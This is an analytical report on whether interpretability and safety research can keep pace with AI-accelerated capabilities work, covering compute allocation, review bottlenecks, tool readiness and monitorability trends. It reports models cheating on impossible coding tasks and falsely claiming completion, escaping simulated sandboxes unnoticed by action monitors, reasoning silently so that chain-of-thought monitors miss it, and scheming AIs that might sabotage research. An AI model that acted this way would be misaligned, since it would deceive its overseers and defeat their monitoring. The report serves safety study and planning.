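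More direct evidence also suggests that progress has sped up. METR spent about 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data and interviewing staff. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR believes much of this speedup is due to AI. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that both organisations are very uncertain how to interpret it. The estimate is also for well-specified tasks, the kind where agents have a clear score.

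Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions how much of the credit AI deserves. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. But when AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If AI doubles labour productivity and the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast. The labour gain speeds it up by a factor of 1.46 and the compute gain by a factor of 1.37. AI then directly contributes 55% of the acceleration that METR credited to it, or 44% of the total.

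Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from the company's incentives, so the 44% depends on that inference. The inference is plausible given the very rapid growth in total spending that Josh You describes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, though that total also includes compute for customers. If Tadepalli is right, an interpretability team that gets the same agents but no additional compute should expect a smaller gain than the company's overall figure, unless its experiments need very little compute.

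### How companies divide their compute

Anthropic measured how it divided its compute over one week in July. It tracks this partly because outsiders can verify compute more easily than most other inputs to research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But the share that goes to safety is a poor measure of safety effort. According to IT之家, Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models. A team of 50 interpretability researchers patching small models could use less compute than one large training experiment.

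The share also depends on what counts as safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes counting any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. An interpretability project that helps a company train better models would then count as capabilities research. In the paper's hypothetical company report, capabilities research takes 64% of the compute and other research takes 4%. Such a company could double the compute for other research by moving a sixteenth of its capabilities compute there. The extra compute would help teams that train large dictionaries, but not teams that lack people to interpret the results.

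### When interpretability gains more

The following invented projects each take 100 hours without agents. Agents speed up most of the work tenfold, but they do not shorten the time spent waiting for compute or the time that requires human judgment.

| Project | Waiting for compute | Human judgment | Other work | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a training method | 40 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 1.8× |
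| Building a probe with a clear score | 10 hours | 10 hours | 80 hours | 3.6× |
| Explaining an unfamiliar behaviour | 10 hours | 40 hours | 50 hours | 1.8× |
| Checking a new model for hidden motives | 20 hours | 60 hours | 20 hours | 1.2× |

Interpretability research gains more from automation than capabilities research does when the work has a clear score and needs little compute, as in the probe project. It gains less when people have to check every conclusion carefully. The two fields gain equally when human judgment takes up as much time in interpretability as compute does in capabilities research.

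Better agents could change this balance. If agents chose experiments well enough to cut the waiting time by a factor of 2.3, as in TasteVal, the training project would become 3.1 times faster than without agents, while the project explaining a behaviour would become only 2.0 times faster. If reliable automated checks halved the time for human judgment instead, the training project would become 2.0 times faster and the explanation project 2.9 times. So far, the evidence of progress is stronger for choosing experiments than for replacing human judgment, which favours capabilities research.

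Companies can also buy more compute much faster than they can train experts. With four times the compute and no other change, the training project would run 4 times as fast as it would without agents, and the explanation project only 2.1 times as fast. But if frontier models also grew fourfold, each experiment near the frontier would need four times the compute, and the training project would gain nothing from the extra compute. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate describes this situation.

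The hours that need human judgment may shrink as well. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the share of research tasks that only people can do falls as AI improves. In the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, AI develops its own successors and only compute limits the pace. Interpretability might then speed up as much as capabilities research, if people were willing to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. Otherwise, people would still have to examine the evidence themselves, and capabilities research would pull ahead.

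## Can safety research keep pace?

Keeping pace could mean that the output of safety research grows as fast as that of automated capabilities research, or that researchers have adequate tools ready before anyone uses each stronger model. Having the tools ready matters more for preventing harm, and an accurate forecast of output growth may not predict whether that happens.

### Equal growth or tools ready in time

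Equal growth compares rates. If agents triple the output of capabilities research, safety research keeps pace by at least tripling its own. Readiness compares dates:

margin = date of a model's first risky use − date when adequate tools are ready.

Safety research keeps pace in this sense if the margin is never negative. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the aim as success at interpretability "before models reach an overwhelming level of power".

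The first risky use of a model may come well before its release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. If a company lets a new model help build its successor, interpretability tools have to be ready before that work starts.

In an invented example, a much stronger model arrives every 12 months, and preparing the tools to examine it takes 9 months.

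| Scenario | New model every | Preparing tools takes | Equal growth? | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 12 months | 9 months | – | 3 months |
| Both fields three times faster | 4 months | 3 months | Yes | 1 month |
| The same, but new models take twice as much work to examine | 4 months | 6 months | Yes | −2 months |
| Capabilities three times faster, safety only twice, but a simpler tool needs a third of the work | 4 months | 1.5 months | No | 2.5 months |

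In the third scenario, safety research grows as fast as capabilities research and still fails. If the team prepares tools for one model at a time, it falls another two months behind with every model. In the fourth, safety research grows more slowly but is ready in time if the simpler tool is adequate.

Anthropic had an interpretability tool ready in time to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs, which describe activations in words, and found cases where the model internally represented that it was in a test but its output did not mention this. They confirmed the findings with other methods. Anthropic published the model's safety report in February 2026 but did not publish the NLA method until May, so outside researchers got the tool about three months after the report.

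### Why agents might automate interpretability early

One reason for hope is that researchers can sometimes score an interpretability method without judging its explanations, by measuring whether it helps someone predict what a model will do. Many questions about a model's behaviour take a lot of compute to settle but have clear answers, such as how well the model performs with the best possible prompt, or which of 1,000 training examples would improve it most. A team can find these answers once by brute force, then use them to score any number of methods.

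This makes it possible to train agents to invent interpretability methods:

1. A research agent develops a method using one set of prediction tasks.
2. It applies the method to the model and stores the results, without seeing the test tasks.
3. A second agent attempts the test tasks, once with the stored results and once without them.
4. The research agent earns a reward for any gain in accuracy and any saving in compute.

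In symbols, the reward is the average over the test tasks of

(accuracy with − accuracy without) + λ × (compute without − compute with),

where λ sets the value of saved compute. If brute force takes 100 GPU-hours and the second agent reaches the same accuracy in 10, the method earns credit for the 90 hours saved. A probe built for one question would earn little, because the test tasks ask about other things.

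The scheme doesn't require an agreed definition of a good explanation, which researchers lack. It could start while people can still control models by watching their behaviour, so the tools would be ready for models that are harder to control. Companies would also have a commercial reason to fund it, since the same methods could improve their models' performance.

When this could happen depends on how long a task the agents must be able to complete. Suppose inventing a method takes a person between 40 and 1,000 hours, and the length of task agents can complete doubles every 100 to 250 days. Going from 40 to 1,000 hours would take about 4.6 doublings, or between 15 months and a little over three years. Even people who accept the argument could therefore disagree by years about the date.

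Karvonen and colleagues have already run a test close to this kind of scoring, and activation-reading tools did not help agents predict the effects of editing a prompt. The test supports the claim that researchers can build the scoring system. It also shows that current methods would get no reward from it, though agents might still invent better ones.

A method that scores well might also fail on the questions that matter most for safety. Finding a model's best possible performance resembles detecting deliberate underperformance, so a method trained on the first might help with the second. Detecting a plan that a model pursues over months is harder, because the short texts used in training may contain no trace of such plans. Researchers could ask a language model to judge whether a method had found one, but the research agent might then learn to exploit the judge's biases.

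### Carlsmith's conditions

Alignment research, which includes interpretability, tries to make AI systems behave as intended. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of automating this research safely if people can evaluate the work, the AIs do not undermine it, and there is enough time and investment.

The aim is to build AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that this is easier than directly aligning a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), and that the resulting AIs could help with the remaining alignment work. Companies already expect to develop more capable AI in a similar way, by automating capabilities research step by step.

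How well people can evaluate the work depends on what kind of work it is. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds, to which the table adds examples from interpretability:

| Kind of work | How people evaluate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A score | Reducing a probe's error rate |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and expert interpretation | Explaining how a model adds numbers |
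| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Deciding whether all the evidence shows that a model is safe |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about normal science because people have a good record of evaluating it in fields such as physics and biology. Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, since disagreements among experts in philosophy or politics often last for centuries. Carlsmith suggests automating experimental work first, then using a large number of experiments to test ways of checking conceptual work.

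Interpretability would be especially useful when AIs do the research, because it can help check the AIs as well as their results. If people cannot tell whether an AI's argument is right, they might still learn from its activations whether it was trying to get the answer right. But people would first need to check by other means that they can trust the interpretability tools.

The second condition concerns scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues a goal of its own. A scheming AI could sabotage research or hold back its best work. Carlsmith discusses three ways to deal with this:

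- use AIs that do not have long-term goals;
- detect scheming and prevent it;
- as a temporary and dangerous last resort, accept work from AIs that may be scheming, but only where people can check it very thoroughly.

The last option suits experimental interpretability better than conceptual work, because people can rerun the experiments.

Carlsmith has no clever solution for the third condition. Even a very good AI researcher won't help if it arrives too late or a company gives it too little compute. Evaluation problems slow capabilities research too, so companies have a strong incentive to solve them. But mistakes in capabilities research usually do less harm, and the solutions may come only after that research has sped up so much that little time remains.

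The evidence on the first condition is mixed. Interpretability resembles normal science in that its experiments are quick and can test causes. But Méloux and colleagues found that even perfect experimental results could not single out one explanation of a tiny network, and Bai and colleagues found reproducibility failures in more than 90% of the studies they checked. Physics has coped with similar problems over decades, as later work exposed earlier errors, but safety researchers may not have that long.

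### How sound-looking research could mislead

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that automated research could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. The paper focuses on the overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to be scheming. Producing this assessment involves tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors. More review will not remove errors that come from a blind spot the reviewers share.

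One such task is deciding how much to infer from a test about the real danger. Nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does, so researchers use substitutes such as probes or models with planted flaws. Another task is combining studies that rely on the same assumption.

A simple calculation shows how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and ten studies all find no sign of it. A safe model would always pass each study, and a scheming one would pass half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100. Now suppose that all ten rely on one assumption about how scheming appears in activations. If it is wrong, a scheming model passes every study. With a 10% chance that it is wrong,

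P(all ten pass | scheming) = 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101,

and the chance that the model is scheming is about 1 in 41, a hundred times higher. Ten more studies with the same assumption would lower it only from 2.46% to 2.44%. Agents that produce many similar studies could make a safety assessment much longer without making it much stronger.

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to catch than people's. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. Copies of one model are likely to repeat the same mistakes. Reviewers also miss more errors when they have too much to read. Eventually, the research may include arguments that no person can follow.

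Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to solve, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. Many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch, but reviewers could miss them in harder work that they cannot check simply by running the code.

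Science has often recovered from bad judgment. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. A mistaken safety assessment may be impossible to correct this way, because people may discover the error only after a dangerous model is in use.

This argument applies most strongly to the final decision about whether a model is safe, and much less to building a tool whose performance can be clearly scored. Chen and colleagues chose alignment failures with public benchmarks partly so that they could judge fixes by measurement rather than opinion. They accept that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Someone still has to decide what the benchmark results mean for a model in real use.

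Bowkis and colleagues explain why agents' errors might escape review more often than people's, but do not measure how often this happens. Human research has blind spots too, and some of the agents' errors may be easy for other agents to find.

The three positions differ mainly on whether skill on tasks with known answers carries over to tasks without them. The hopeful argument depends on skill at predicting behaviour carrying over to detecting hidden danger. Carlsmith expects large amounts of experimental work to show how far such skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can confirm this directly without a way to evaluate the harder task. They suggest a partial test on problems that experts can judge but non-experts cannot. If non-experts working with agents reach the experts' answers, the supervision method has worked in at least one case where the supervisors could not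 judge the answer unaided.

### Models are becoming harder to monitor

The amount of safety research needed is also growing. Developers now often monitor an AI agent by having another model read its actions and the reasoning it writes down. This works less well if the agent can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers expected, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the accompanying technical report. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures:

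- **Reasoning without writing:** GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best among the tested models was about 6 minutes.
- **Controlling written reasoning:** recent models were better at leaving out content when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
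- **Avoiding a monitor:** researchers asked models to break out of weak simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. When Claude Mythos 5.2 tried, it escaped unnoticed 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The last figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by a code name, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

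The maths result shows what a model can do without writing. It doesn't show that the model hides dangerous plans, but it does make interpretability more necessary. If a model can internally do reasoning that would take a student 40 minutes, a monitor that reads only its text could miss a fairly long chain of thought. Lindsey reports that Anthropic also found Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

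Reading a model's written reasoning is also one of the simple methods that Google DeepMind advises researchers to try before anything more complex. As this method becomes less reliable, researchers will need methods that take more work and are harder to check. The third scenario in the table, where new models take twice as much work to examine, then becomes more likely.

### Two teams narrow their goals

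Two leading interpretability teams have responded to faster AI progress by aiming for useful results sooner. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now starts with a real goal, such as making a future model believe nobody is testing it, and looks for a "proxy task" that researchers can measure on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had made progress towards the real goal.

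In their main example, Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, which raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour from zero to about 8%. Nanda stresses that this simple method did not need a detailed account of the model's circuits.

Anthropic's team described a similar change in December 2026. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey says it now prioritises research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic research, including on how models generalise from their training.

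Narrower goals ease the judgment bottleneck when they come with a good measure of success, because agents can then work without waiting for a person to interpret every result. But people still have to choose the measure, and even experts can easily choose a poor one, as Google DeepMind did in its work on SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 improving SAEs' scores for reconstructing activations with few features. It now says it learned little in the first six months, because nobody knew how much a somewhat better score mattered.

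The team learned more from practical tasks. The researchers had predicted that classifiers built from SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. Nanda reports that SAEs were good for generating explanations nobody had thought of, but did worse than simple probes and steering when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

To lose less time to such mistakes, Nanda's team now aims to explore a topic for two weeks before looking for an objective task to test what it has found. A six-month project would include 13 such checks. Agents could save researchers time on each check by running the experiments, but people would still decide whether the task was a fair test.

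Investigations of real incidents benefit less. If a model plants a security flaw in monitoring code, people need to know whether it was confused or did it on purpose. Nanda considers this a tractable interpretability problem, but no benchmark contains the answer for a new incident. As Anthropic's team does more of this work, it may need more expert judgment even though its goals are narrower.

One commenter on Google DeepMind's post criticized the narrower approach, arguing that open-ended curiosity often drives the most important discoveries and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, also objects that researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals but have to compete with methods that skip it. The work that survives is then whatever scores best on the chosen measure,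 even if it adds little understanding.

Defenders of narrower goals reply that most progress comes from small improvements, and Google DeepMind does not ask everyone to stop ambitious research. If the critics are right, narrower goals will leave researchers better prepared for the next model or two but less prepared for models that behave in ways today's tests do not cover.

### What each response would relieve

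More compute for safety research would speed up the production of large feature dictionaries and experiments on frontier-sized models, but it would do little for studies limited by the time people need to interpret results. The need for compute could rise sharply in one case Carlsmith describes. If ordinary training turned out to produce scheming models, researchers might have to train many models in different ways to learn how to prevent scheming.

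**More reviewers** would directly relieve the shortage of judgment. *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on reverse engineering, a part of interpretability. If each spent half of a 40-hour week reviewing, and each study took 20 hours to review, they could review 100 to 200 studies a week. Training more experts would take years. New reviewers would help more if they came from different backgrounds, because people with the same training tend to miss the same errors.

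Better automatic checks would reduce each reviewer's work. In the August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues made agents write a short paper about each method before seeing any results. The agents could not change the paper afterwards, so they could not invent a new rationale to fit the results. A monitor also rejected methods whose code did not match the paper. Checks like these catch some dishonest or careless reporting, but they cannot show that a method matters.

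*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a more ambitious plan from Transluce, an AI oversight organisation. Transluce wants to train a model on many experiments on another model, then on oversight tasks with verified answers, and finally to answer questions such as whether the other model has an objective it would not disclose. The oversight model would turn a vague question into a testable one and produce the data to answer it. If this works, it would reduce the human judgment needed to design stimuli as well as to interpret results. The plan faces the same doubt about whether skill on verified tasks carries over to unverified ones, and it could need a lot of compute if every new model requires a new set of experiments.

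**A waiting period** would give researchers more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. This could help with every bottleneck, but most with work that must be done in sequence, because extra chips or reviewers speed it up only slightly. An example is finding a problem, explaining it, fixing it and testing the fix.

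At two studies a week, one researcher could review about 17 studies in 60 days or 26 in 90. The wait would also make large computations easier to fit in. The cross-layer transcoder for Kimi K3 in the earlier example needs about 550,000 H100-hours, which about 380 H100s could supply in 60 days, or 255 in 90.

In the third scenario in the table, tools take six months and a new model arrives every four. A 60-day wait would close that gap if it delayed each new model by the full two months. The actual delay could be shorter, because a company could keep working on the next model using older ones. The wait would also achieve little if outside researchers had no access to the model, or if the company could go ahead regardless of what they found. Amodei's proposal addresses these problems by placing evaluators inside the companies and giving the government power to block risky training.

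### Measurements that would change a forecast

The following measurements would be most useful if researchers repeated them with each new generation of models.

| Measurement | Starting point | More hopeful if | More doubtful if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between a tool being ready and a model's first internal use | NLAs were ready before Claude Opus 4.6's release | Tools are ready earlier for each new model | Tools are ready only after internal use has begun |
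| Benefit of activation-reading tools for predicting natural behaviour | None in Karvonen and colleagues' test | Agents with the tools clearly beat agents without them | There is still no benefit on newer models |
| Difficulty of maths problems solved without written reasoning | About 40 minutes for a strong student | It levels off, or tools can read the hidden steps | It rises and the tools do not improve |
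| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 45% for Claude Opus 4.7 | The rate falls close to zero, including on new tests | The rate stays high or the cheating becomes harder to detect |
| Expert opinion of agents' open-ended research | Reviewers rejected both papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study | Experts accept papers without knowing who wrote them | Experts keep finding the same weaknesses |
| Share of known problems found by automated review | MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 that people found | The share rises faster than the volume of research | The share stays the same while the volume grows |

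The last measurement must account for the number of studies. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of serious errors, and agents then increase the number of studies fivefold with the same number of errors per study. Even if reviewers improve to catching 90%, the number of undetected errors rises to two and a half times its original level. Reviewers would have to catch 96% to keep that number from rising.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a direct way to measure error detection. One team tells an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with the help of agents. The first team knows where the errors are, so it can count the ones the second team misses. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest giving agents the notes and code from a finished research project and comparing how they continue it with what the human researchers did. If agents began to choose next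 steps as good as the researchers', that would be evidence that the shortage of judgment was easing.

Public goals with deadlines can show whether safety work is on schedule. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a February 2026 goal to build an internal method for finding ways around the company's chemical and biological weapons safeguards. By 1 January 2027, the method had to match or outperform everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic reports that it reached the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

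That goal concerned misuse and Anthropic judged its own success, so it provides little evidence about interpretability. But a company could set a similar goal for interpretability, with outside judges. It could promise that, before the next much stronger model starts helping with research, agents that can read that model's activations will explain its unplanned behaviour better than agents that can only talk to it. If the company missed that deadline, forecasters should become more pessimistic about readiness, even if the company's researchers had published twice as many papers as the year before.
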